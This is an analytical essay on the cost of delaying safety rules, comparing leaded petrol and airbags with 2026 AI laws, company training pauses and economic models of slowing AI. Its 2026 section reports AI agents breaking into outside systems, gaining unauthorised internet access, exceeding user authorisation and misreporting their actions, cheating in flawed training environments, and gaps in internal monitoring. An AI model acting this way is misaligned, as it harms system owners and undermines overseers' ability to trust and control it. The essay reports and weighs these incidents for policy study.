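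In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on it. Several medical professors argued that the makers should have to prove leaded petrol safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl, the company that GM, DuPont and Standard Oil had created to make the lead additive, replied that industrial progress depended on it and called it an "apparent gift of God". Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers.

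The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM funded and conducted all the studies of the additive.

This control over research probably delayed a rule for longer than any lobbying did. Waiting for proof of harm meant never acting, because nobody independent was looking for it. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in the bodies of Mexican farmers who lived far from any traffic and concluded that it was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. According to Patterson, visitors from Ethyl then tried to buy him with research money. He refused, and lost his contracts with the Public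 Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

The companies also denied that they had an alternative. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel, but by 1925 he and his superior were saying only lead would work. Alcohol cost more, so the net loss from choosing lead is the harm lead did minus the extra cost of using alcohol.

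A DuPont scientist later told Needleman over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. Needleman's memory of one conversation is weak evidence, but it fits a wider pattern. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, found that in virtually every case they reviewed, the industry thought it profitable to carry on.

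In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl and DuPont sued. A newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. One court set the rule aside, but a higher one restored it in 1976. From 1976 to 1980, the lead used in petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

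Part of that fall would have happened without the rule. GM had sold Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that new cars would have catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol, and the lawsuits could delay only the reduction of lead in fuel for older cars. The Oxford Lead Symposium adds that the EPA still wanted a health rule, because somebody might invent a converter that tolerated lead.

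### What the delay cost

The EPA's 1985 study *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* gives a yearly net benefit to use in the delay formula. It estimated that a later step in the phase-down would bring $1.3 billion in benefits in 1986, after subtracting refiners' costs. Including the effect of lead on adults' blood pressure, which was less certain at the time, raised the estimate to $7.2 billion.

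The 1973 rule set its final limit for January 1979. After the lawsuits the EPA moved the date to October 1979, and a petrol shortage then led it to allow another year. With the 1986 benefit as a rough stand-in for the earlier step, a 3% discount rate gives these losses in 1983 dollars:

| Delay | Without blood pressure | With blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months, from the lawsuits | $1.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
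| 21 months, including the petrol shortage | $2.2 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 20 years, if independent research had led to a rule in 1959 | $19.8 billion | $108.5 billion |

The last row is the most important and the hardest to defend. It rests on the assumptions that publicly funded scientists would have discovered the harm from low exposure two decades earlier, and that Americans burned as much leaded petrol in 1959 as in 1986. That earlier discovery date is as uncertain as the start date for Golden Rice. But the nine-month figure greatly understates the harm from the industry's opposition, because it leaves out everything before 1973.

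Estimates of the total harm are larger still. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) calculated that exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 each. Tsai and Hatfield (2011) valued the worldwide phase-out at $2.4 trillion a year, partly by attributing a large fall in crime to it, which other researchers dispute. Neither estimate separates the harm caused by the industry's delay from the harm done during the time any government would have needed to act.

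Japan was the first country to regulate the lead additive in petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, and Britain acted later than both Japan and the United States. In a 1995 statement that the symposium collected, the additive's British maker, Associated Octel, still described lead as a natural toxin like "alcohol, sugar and salt". In 2010 Octel's successor, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep buying the additive. It had also paid Iraqi officials to ensure that a rival product failed its test. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

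### Airbags

In July 1969 the US Transportation Department proposed requiring inflatable restraints in cars. Front airbags did not reach every new American car until the 1998 model year, and every new light truck until a year later.

Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, asked President Nixon to ease car safety rules in a White House meeting recorded in April 1971. That autumn the Department of Transportation postponed its automatic restraint requirement and let carmakers instead fit a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated the device so much that Congress intervened in 1974, so the companies were not the only obstacle to safer cars. In 1977 the department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by the 1984 model year, but the Reagan administration cancelled the order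 in 1981.

Insurers, who pay for injuries, challenged the cancellation in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful and wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". A new rule took full effect with 1990 models. Congress made airbags themselves compulsory in 1991, when Chrysler was already advertising them.

The road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that front airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017 and about 50,000 between 1987 and 2017. The cancelled 1977 order would have covered all new cars six years before its replacement did. The cancellation led to far fewer deaths than the roughly 17,000 that airbags would prevent in six years at the 2017 rate. Carmakers had planned to meet the order with automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and people could have detached many of those belts.

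The fight also led carmakers to campaign for seat belt laws, because the 1984 rule would have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population had made people wear belts. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about half in 1990. Belts saved nearly 15,000 lives in 2017, more than five times as many as airbags. If the carmakers' campaign brought the belt laws forward by even a few years, it may have made up for much of the harm from the delay, although nobody designed the policy to do that.

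Early airbags also killed about 290 people, many of them children, by inflating too forcefully in minor crashes. Engineers then made them inflate more gently. Most of what they learned about the problem came from cars already on the road, so the long wait had little value as a way to learn more before acting.

### How often warnings turn out to be false

In the cases of leaded petrol and airbags, the warnings were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects many more such cases, including mercury in Japan's Minamata Bay and a pesticide that made workers infertile. It concludes that governments usually had more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive.

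The agency chose its cases on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health scientists. For the first volume, published in 2001, it told contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That is fairer to the officials, but the editors already knew the outcomes when they helped choose the cases. A collection of disasters can be used to show how companies and governments ignore warnings, but not to estimate how often warnings are correct.

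The first volume contained no false alarms, although its editors had asked industry representatives for examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms, which they assessed in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

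Four of the 88 cases were false alarms on which governments had acted: an American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. The science was unsettled in another third, and most of the rest were alarms on which no government had acted or rules that had replaced one risk with another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

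Their figures don't support such a general conclusion. The 88 are complaints that critics had published, not a sample of safety rules, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which rules prove unnecessary. Maynard, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, raised the deeper problem that when companies abandon a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether it would have hurt anyone. Similarly, a ban often prevents people from gathering the evidence that would prove it mistaken.

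In a critique published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objects that the study put GM crops among the unsettled cases. The study's definition also counts a rule as justified whenever the risk is real, however small the risk or expensive the rule. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that doesn't show whether the controls were worth their cost. By the same test, Germany's nuclear closures could never be a false alarm, because reactors do sometimes melt down, yet Jarvis and colleagues found that the closures cost billions of euros a year.

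Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002) complained that most of the first volume's lessons were too obvious to dispute and that some of the others would stop all innovation. One of the obvious lessons, that governments should pay for independent monitoring, still seems worth applying to AI. The leaded petrol industry needed to win the argument only once, in 1926, because nobody outside it collected data for decades afterwards.

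### AI laws that arrived late or weaker

Companies opposed most of the main AI laws of the past three years, and several of those laws now take effect later than their drafters intended.

| Rule | Earlier start date | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety plans for the largest models | January 2025, under SB 1047 | January 2026, under SB 53 |
| New York: RAISE Act | About March 2026 | January 2027 |
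| EU: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| EU: high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Colorado: assessments to prevent discrimination by AI | February 2026, then June 2026 | Replaced before it took effect |

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, obtained amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size instead of their use and could give the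 public a false sense of security.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability.

The veto therefore delayed published safety plans by a year. The delay probably mattered little, because the leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such plans, and most did. Losing the audits was a bigger change. The companies' lobbying plausibly tipped the decision, since Newsom's reasons resembled theirs, but he also had his own reasons to protect an industry based in his state. The state also learned during that year, because a panel of experts Newsom appointed wrote a report that shaped SB 53.

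New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, allowed fines of up to $30 million, and taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and moved the start date to January 2027.

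During the nine extra months before New York's law takes effect, New Yorkers lose only what it adds to California's SB 53, which has applied to the same developers since January 2026. One addition is a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, instead of 15 days. Losing the ban could matter much more, but no company has yet faced such a ban, so it is unclear whether it would have kept any dangerous model off the market.

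AI laboratories have also supported some laws, including California's SB 813. As first introduced, it offered developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body certified their safety practices, so a laboratory could favour it for reasons other than safety. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. If these apply to the companies that SB 1047 would have covered, the veto of SB 1047 only delayed outside audits.

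### Europe's missing standards

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the European Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November.

But the technical standards were also late. The Commission had wanted them by April 2025, and the committees were still drafting them when it proposed the delay. Companies that follow official standards can presume they comply with the law. Without them, each company would have had to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" required. Lobbying and late standards overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

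The details of the proposal help separate them a little. The Commission originally wanted the duties for uses such as hiring to begin six months after it declared the standards ready, and no later than December 2027. The Parliament and the member governments chose December 2027 as a fixed date instead. If the standards are ready by the end of 2026, the original proposal would have started the duties in mid-2027, and the last five or six months of the delay would come from the choice of a fixed date. Companies wanted a date they could plan for, which is reasonable, but the people the rules protect would wait longer for that protection.

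Industry may also have influenced how long the standards took. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main drafting committee worked for companies or consultancies. That doesn't establish that they slowed the drafting, since standards need people who know how the products work, and disagreement among experts would have taken time anyway.

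### Attempts to override the states

American technology companies would prefer one federal law to 50 state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House released a framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. The order, the framework and the proposed statement are not statutes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

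The pressure still seems to have had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado might have weakened the act without the lawsuits. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

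In Utah the opposition came from the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and his bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session, so the delay may be about a year. As in New York, the loss is smaller than it looks because the same developers already publish safety plans under SB 53, although the child protection plans would have been new.

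Defenders of state laws have also delayed a safety rule. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

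If Congress had passed the draft quickly, federal audits might have started sooner, but there would have been no new state rules for three years. The opponents probably changed the bill more than they delayed it. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ban into a minimum standard, which would let stricter state laws survive.

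### Campaign money and the November results

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, launched in August 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, supports candidates who favour stricter rules. AI companies and their investors have therefore funded both sides. Businesses were similarly divided over airbags, with insurers fighting carmakers.

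| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates, 85% against 59%, are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of the money also went into primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' spending before the vote had gone to contested general-election races.

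When the industry took risks in November, it mostly lost. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), or over $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, but she lost. Democrats won clear majorities in both houses, so candidates like Graham might have lost whatever their views on AI.

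The industry's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, in a June Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so he should have won if money decided the race. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law, won seats in the House.

This spending did not clearly delay any AI safety law. New York had already passed the RAISE Act when the campaign against Bores began to spend heavily. The money could have deterred other legislators from proposing bills. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that this was the aim. Deterrence is hard to detect because bills that are never written leave no record. The election results will probably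 weaken any deterrent effect. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect states to act faster than Congress.

### The companies' case

Companies argue that early or badly written rules do harm, and some of their arguments are good. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that state laws can contradict each other. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others limit the personal information they may collect to do so. Schruers also expects small businesses to suffer most, and some services to leave states where complying is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

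The argument about small businesses is much weaker for laws on the most capable models. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only those that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. But the overlap between state laws supports the industry's wider point, because a second state that requires a slightly different safety plan from California's adds paperwork but little safety.

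The trade group CCIA puts the federal government's gain from overriding state laws at about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Like the largest estimates for GM crops, it is weak because it attributes a broad economic change to one cause. A rule about safety plans at a few laboratories gives a hospital or a law firm almost no reason to adopt AI more slowly.

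Newsom's objection to SB 1047 is more serious. A rule that relies on the wrong measure can reassure people without protecting them, and the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Delay has some option value if somebody uses the time to look for a better measure, as Newsom's panel did. It is worth less if legislators can easily correct an early mistake. Colorado rewrote its law within two years, which suggests that they can, but Europe's restrictions on GM crops long outlasted the scare that produced them.

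A weak rule can also do harm by taking the place of a stronger one. For example, a federal law could require little and override state laws, or a safety certificate could protect a careless developer in court. Advocates of strict regulation therefore sometimes have good reason to oppose a safety bill, and the time they spend improving it is not entirely wasted.

### Why nobody has priced the delay

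No published study appears to estimate how much benefit has been lost by delaying an AI safety law. The dates are easy to establish, but the law's yearly benefit, b, is hard to estimate.

For leaded petrol, the EPA could measure the lead in children's blood before and after the change, but AI safety laws aim mainly at catastrophes that have not happened. As in the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, a law can be worth having even if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by only one in a thousand. A few years of accident records could not reveal an effect that small, so any estimate of it would depend almost entirely on expert judgement.

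The laws also require much that some companies already do, such as publishing safety plans, and in 2026 companies paused some work voluntarily. Only the safety that the laws add counts towards b. To estimate that, an analyst would have to know how a company would behave without the law, and companies have an interest in overstating their voluntary efforts.

Europe's high-risk duties deal with more ordinary harms, such as unfair rejections of job applicants, which researchers could measure. But those duties have not begun anywhere in the EU, so researchers cannot yet compare harms before and after they take effect. The Commission has estimated that its whole package of changes to digital laws, which includes the AI postponement, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It published no matching estimate of the protection that people would lose.

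Some of the information is missing because rules came late. Until SB 53 took effect, no American law required AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a public authority. California's emergency services office must publish a summary of the reports each year from 2027. With several years of those summaries, researchers could at least estimate how often such incidents happen, the kind of information the leaded petrol committee asked the government to gather in 1926.

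## AI training pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026 AI companies delayed some of their own training and releases for safety reasons. They announced most of these delays, so the dates are fairly clear. It is harder to know what would have happened otherwise, because the companies are almost the only source for their original plans.

### What the companies held back

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This follows pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Many of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

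| What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Security incident and a test result | Resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Resumed |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Slowed on 7 August | Test result | Released on 3 September |
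| OpenAI: Astra's advanced cyber functions | From release | Risk of misuse | Open to testers first, with wider access for defenders planned |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Security incident | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October | Test results | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Up to about a month | Security incidents | Resumed by 31 August |
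| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Security incidents | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher safety standard | Still on hold in early December |
| Meta: a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg mentioned his company's delay in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

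OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. The second also covered tests and any use of tools. After the first pause, OpenAI resumed smaller training runs but still held back the largest ones, while work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Outsiders can't check most of these dates. A critic of Anthropic points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. But Anthropic also disclosed the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so it probably did move the date.

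### What prompted the delays

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's first pause followed that month, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, then paused outside tests and some training.

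Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and Teknisk Ukeblad link it to agents' behaviour on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed that behaviour a few hours before it announced the pause on 25 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained unauthorised internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, so the incident that day is the more likely cause.

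OpenAI delayed both Astra releases because of test results. Its safety policy required it to slow development of GPT-6 Astra when early tests suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

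Neither company attributed a pause to a law or a campaign. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the first Astra delay. But Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The request may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the test results are enough to explain the decision.

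Unlike the other cases, Anthropic's pretraining delay did not follow an incident or a failed test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he would delay pretraining further if necessary.

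### What users lost

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, when it was unclear how soon the model would otherwise have come out. If OpenAI would have released it that day, users waited an extra 27 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still assessing the model.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Users therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a newer model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra was due. OpenAI planned to train GPT-6.1 Astra further for use in later GPT-6 models, so users may have received much of its ability in November.

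Each user's loss was small, because strong models remained available throughout. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. As with the late launches in Europe, users lost only the new model's extra value. Suppose 10 million people each get $100 of value a month from their current model and would get $110 from a new one. A 27-day delay would cost them about $89 million in total. Counting the full $110 would give about $980 million, but that wrongly assumes they had no AI model in the meantime.

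Security professionals who protect computer systems probably lost more, because OpenAI withheld the functions most useful to them from the public version of Astra. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Anthropic's Mythos had the longest delay of the year. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Losing a lead mainly hurts Anthropic, because some of its customers would have gone to competitors. Users lost only Mythos's advantage over the best model they could get elsewhere, although over four months that could still be substantial.

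Anthropic's pretraining delay will not affect users until the date the model would otherwise have come out. They may then wait less than six extra weeks for it, because smaller research projects have continued. Amodei expects these projects to make up for some of the delay but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Permanent safety measures may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If computing power limits how much work the company can do, it completes about 17% less of that work, the equivalent of losing two months a year. The two training pauses together lasted less than a month. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost OpenAI only $4–15 million in computing.

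Anthropic's customers also waited for new features. From April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

### What the companies learned while they waited

Both companies learned something during their delays, so waiting had some option value. During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers then released a corrected version, which also benefited people who had never used OpenAI's models.

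In April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. It found problems in more than 10%, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. To test how much these problems mattered, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model would attack computer systems to finish its task, and it behaved worse than it had before the training. This is good evidence that correcting the environments was worth a month's delay, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself.

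It is less clear whether Astra was safe after its delay. In an OpenAI test that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack in simulations. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has corrected the ones that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this by late October.

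### Campaigns for a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no laboratory announced a pause. Musk introduced his own AI company, xAI, that July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he presented this as its existing plan, so it can't be attributed to the letter.

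The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which came from inside the industry, called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. Many Anthropic employees signed it, as did some of the company's senior leaders. Employees have some influence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in that practice.

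OpenAI's first pause began in the same month as the letter, but the security incident is enough to explain it. The letter more plausibly influenced Anthropic's public statements. On 31 August the company mentioned the letter, supported coordinated pacing and promised to say more within weeks. Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, but he runs the company and may have wanted to write it anyway. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for voluntary slowdowns six days earlier, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

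The clearest result of Amodei's essay was a promise, made first by Anthropic and then by OpenAI, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that neither company has fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Altman and Musk also publicly supported a slower pace. OpenAI paused training eight days after the essay, but again it had just had a security incident.

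President Trump opposed a slowdown. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best candidate for an effect of these campaigns, because no incident explains it and the company decided on it around the time of the essay. But some of the campaigners also helped make the decision. Amodei announced the dates on 30 November in a second essay, in which he asked Congress to require safety testing and to limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI.

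On 22 November Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on a common limit to their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better. Exame reported that employees of both companies told Axios some unreleased models might never reach the public, but neither company has announced a general halt.

### Competition and Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic used to have a policy of pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is good evidence of competitive pressure, because a company with a reputation for safety had reason to keep the promise if doing so had few drawbacks.

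Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe. Claude came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, so without the delay it might have come out first.

The pressure continued in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

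Anthropic still accepted delays despite weakening its pledge. By Amodei's account, the company was already holding back Mythos in the month it changed the policy, and the pretraining delay came later. But he called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company acting alone may not be willing to wait much longer.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, according to techtrenches.dev. If he thinks safety requires the longer wait, competition has cut the wait that Anthropic accepts on its own by more than three quarters, and a common rule could reverse that cut.

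## Economic models of slowing AI for safety

Whether pauses like those of 2026 do more good than harm depends on how much risk a month of waiting removes. Nobody has measured this, so economists use models to work out what would have to be true for a delay to be worthwhile. In most of the earlier cases, people could correct a mistake. For example, the Philippines can restore Golden Rice's permit, and Waymo can take its cars off a freeway. But a catastrophe that killed everyone or permanently ended human control over AI could not be undone.

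Suppose that AI's future benefits are worth B today, and that everything else a catastrophe would destroy is worth A. By the general delay formula, waiting d years loses B(1 − e^(−rd)). If waiting also lowers the chance of the catastrophe by Δ, it saves about Δ(A + B). Waiting therefore pays if

Δ > B(1 − e^(−rd)) / (A + B)

At a 3% discount rate, a one-year delay loses about 3% of B. If A is nine times B, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. If a catastrophe would destroy only AI's benefits, that threshold rises to about 3 percentage points. The formula somewhat overstates the loss from waiting, because a delay loses no benefits in cases where AI would have ended in catastrophe anyway.

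The reduction also has to last, because a delay that moves the same danger to next year gains only the year in between. The models below differ mainly in their valuation of A and B and in their assumptions about what people learn during the delay.

### How much risk is growth worth?

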